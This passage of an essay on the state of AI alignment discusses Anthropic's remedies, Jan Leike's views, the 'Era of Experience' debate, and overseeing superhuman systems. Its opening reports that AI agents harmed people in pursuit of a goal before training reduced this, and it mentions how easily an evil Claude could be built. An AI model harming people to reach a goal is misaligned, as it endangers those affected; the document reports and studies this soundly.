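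Anthropic used fairly simple remedies to stop models from harming people in pursuit of a goal: supervised examples, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward modelling. The measured rate of this behaviour fell to essentially zero. These agents had started as language models, which probably helped, since a few examples are enough only if a model already has the concepts they illustrate. The 2018 agenda was right that alignment would have to deal with agents, but the agents later built were trained on text before they learned by acting.

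The ease of these changes is only partly reassuring. Leike notes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as intelligent. Both versions would have been trained on the same books and have the same knowledge of human values.

Future agents may also depend less on human text. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. It agrees that powerful AI will have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and Atari without human examples, than with a language model, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make such a system care about people. *Foom & Doom 2* likewise expects a bigger change of method than the Transformer was. If these predictions are right, much of what pretraining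 now contributes to alignment could disappear, and reward learning would again have to work with agents that hadn't learned their concepts from people. So far, though, the most capable general agents have all started from pretrained models.

Even researchers who are pleased with current models think the hardest part is still to come. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models pretty well aligned but argues that alignment is still hard and unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Leike and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, both think the remaining problem is how to oversee systems smarter than people.

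Leike calls the present situation "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on oversight of hard tasks without clear right answers and, by his account, made little progress. He and his co-authors had proposed recursive reward modelling for such tasks in 2018.
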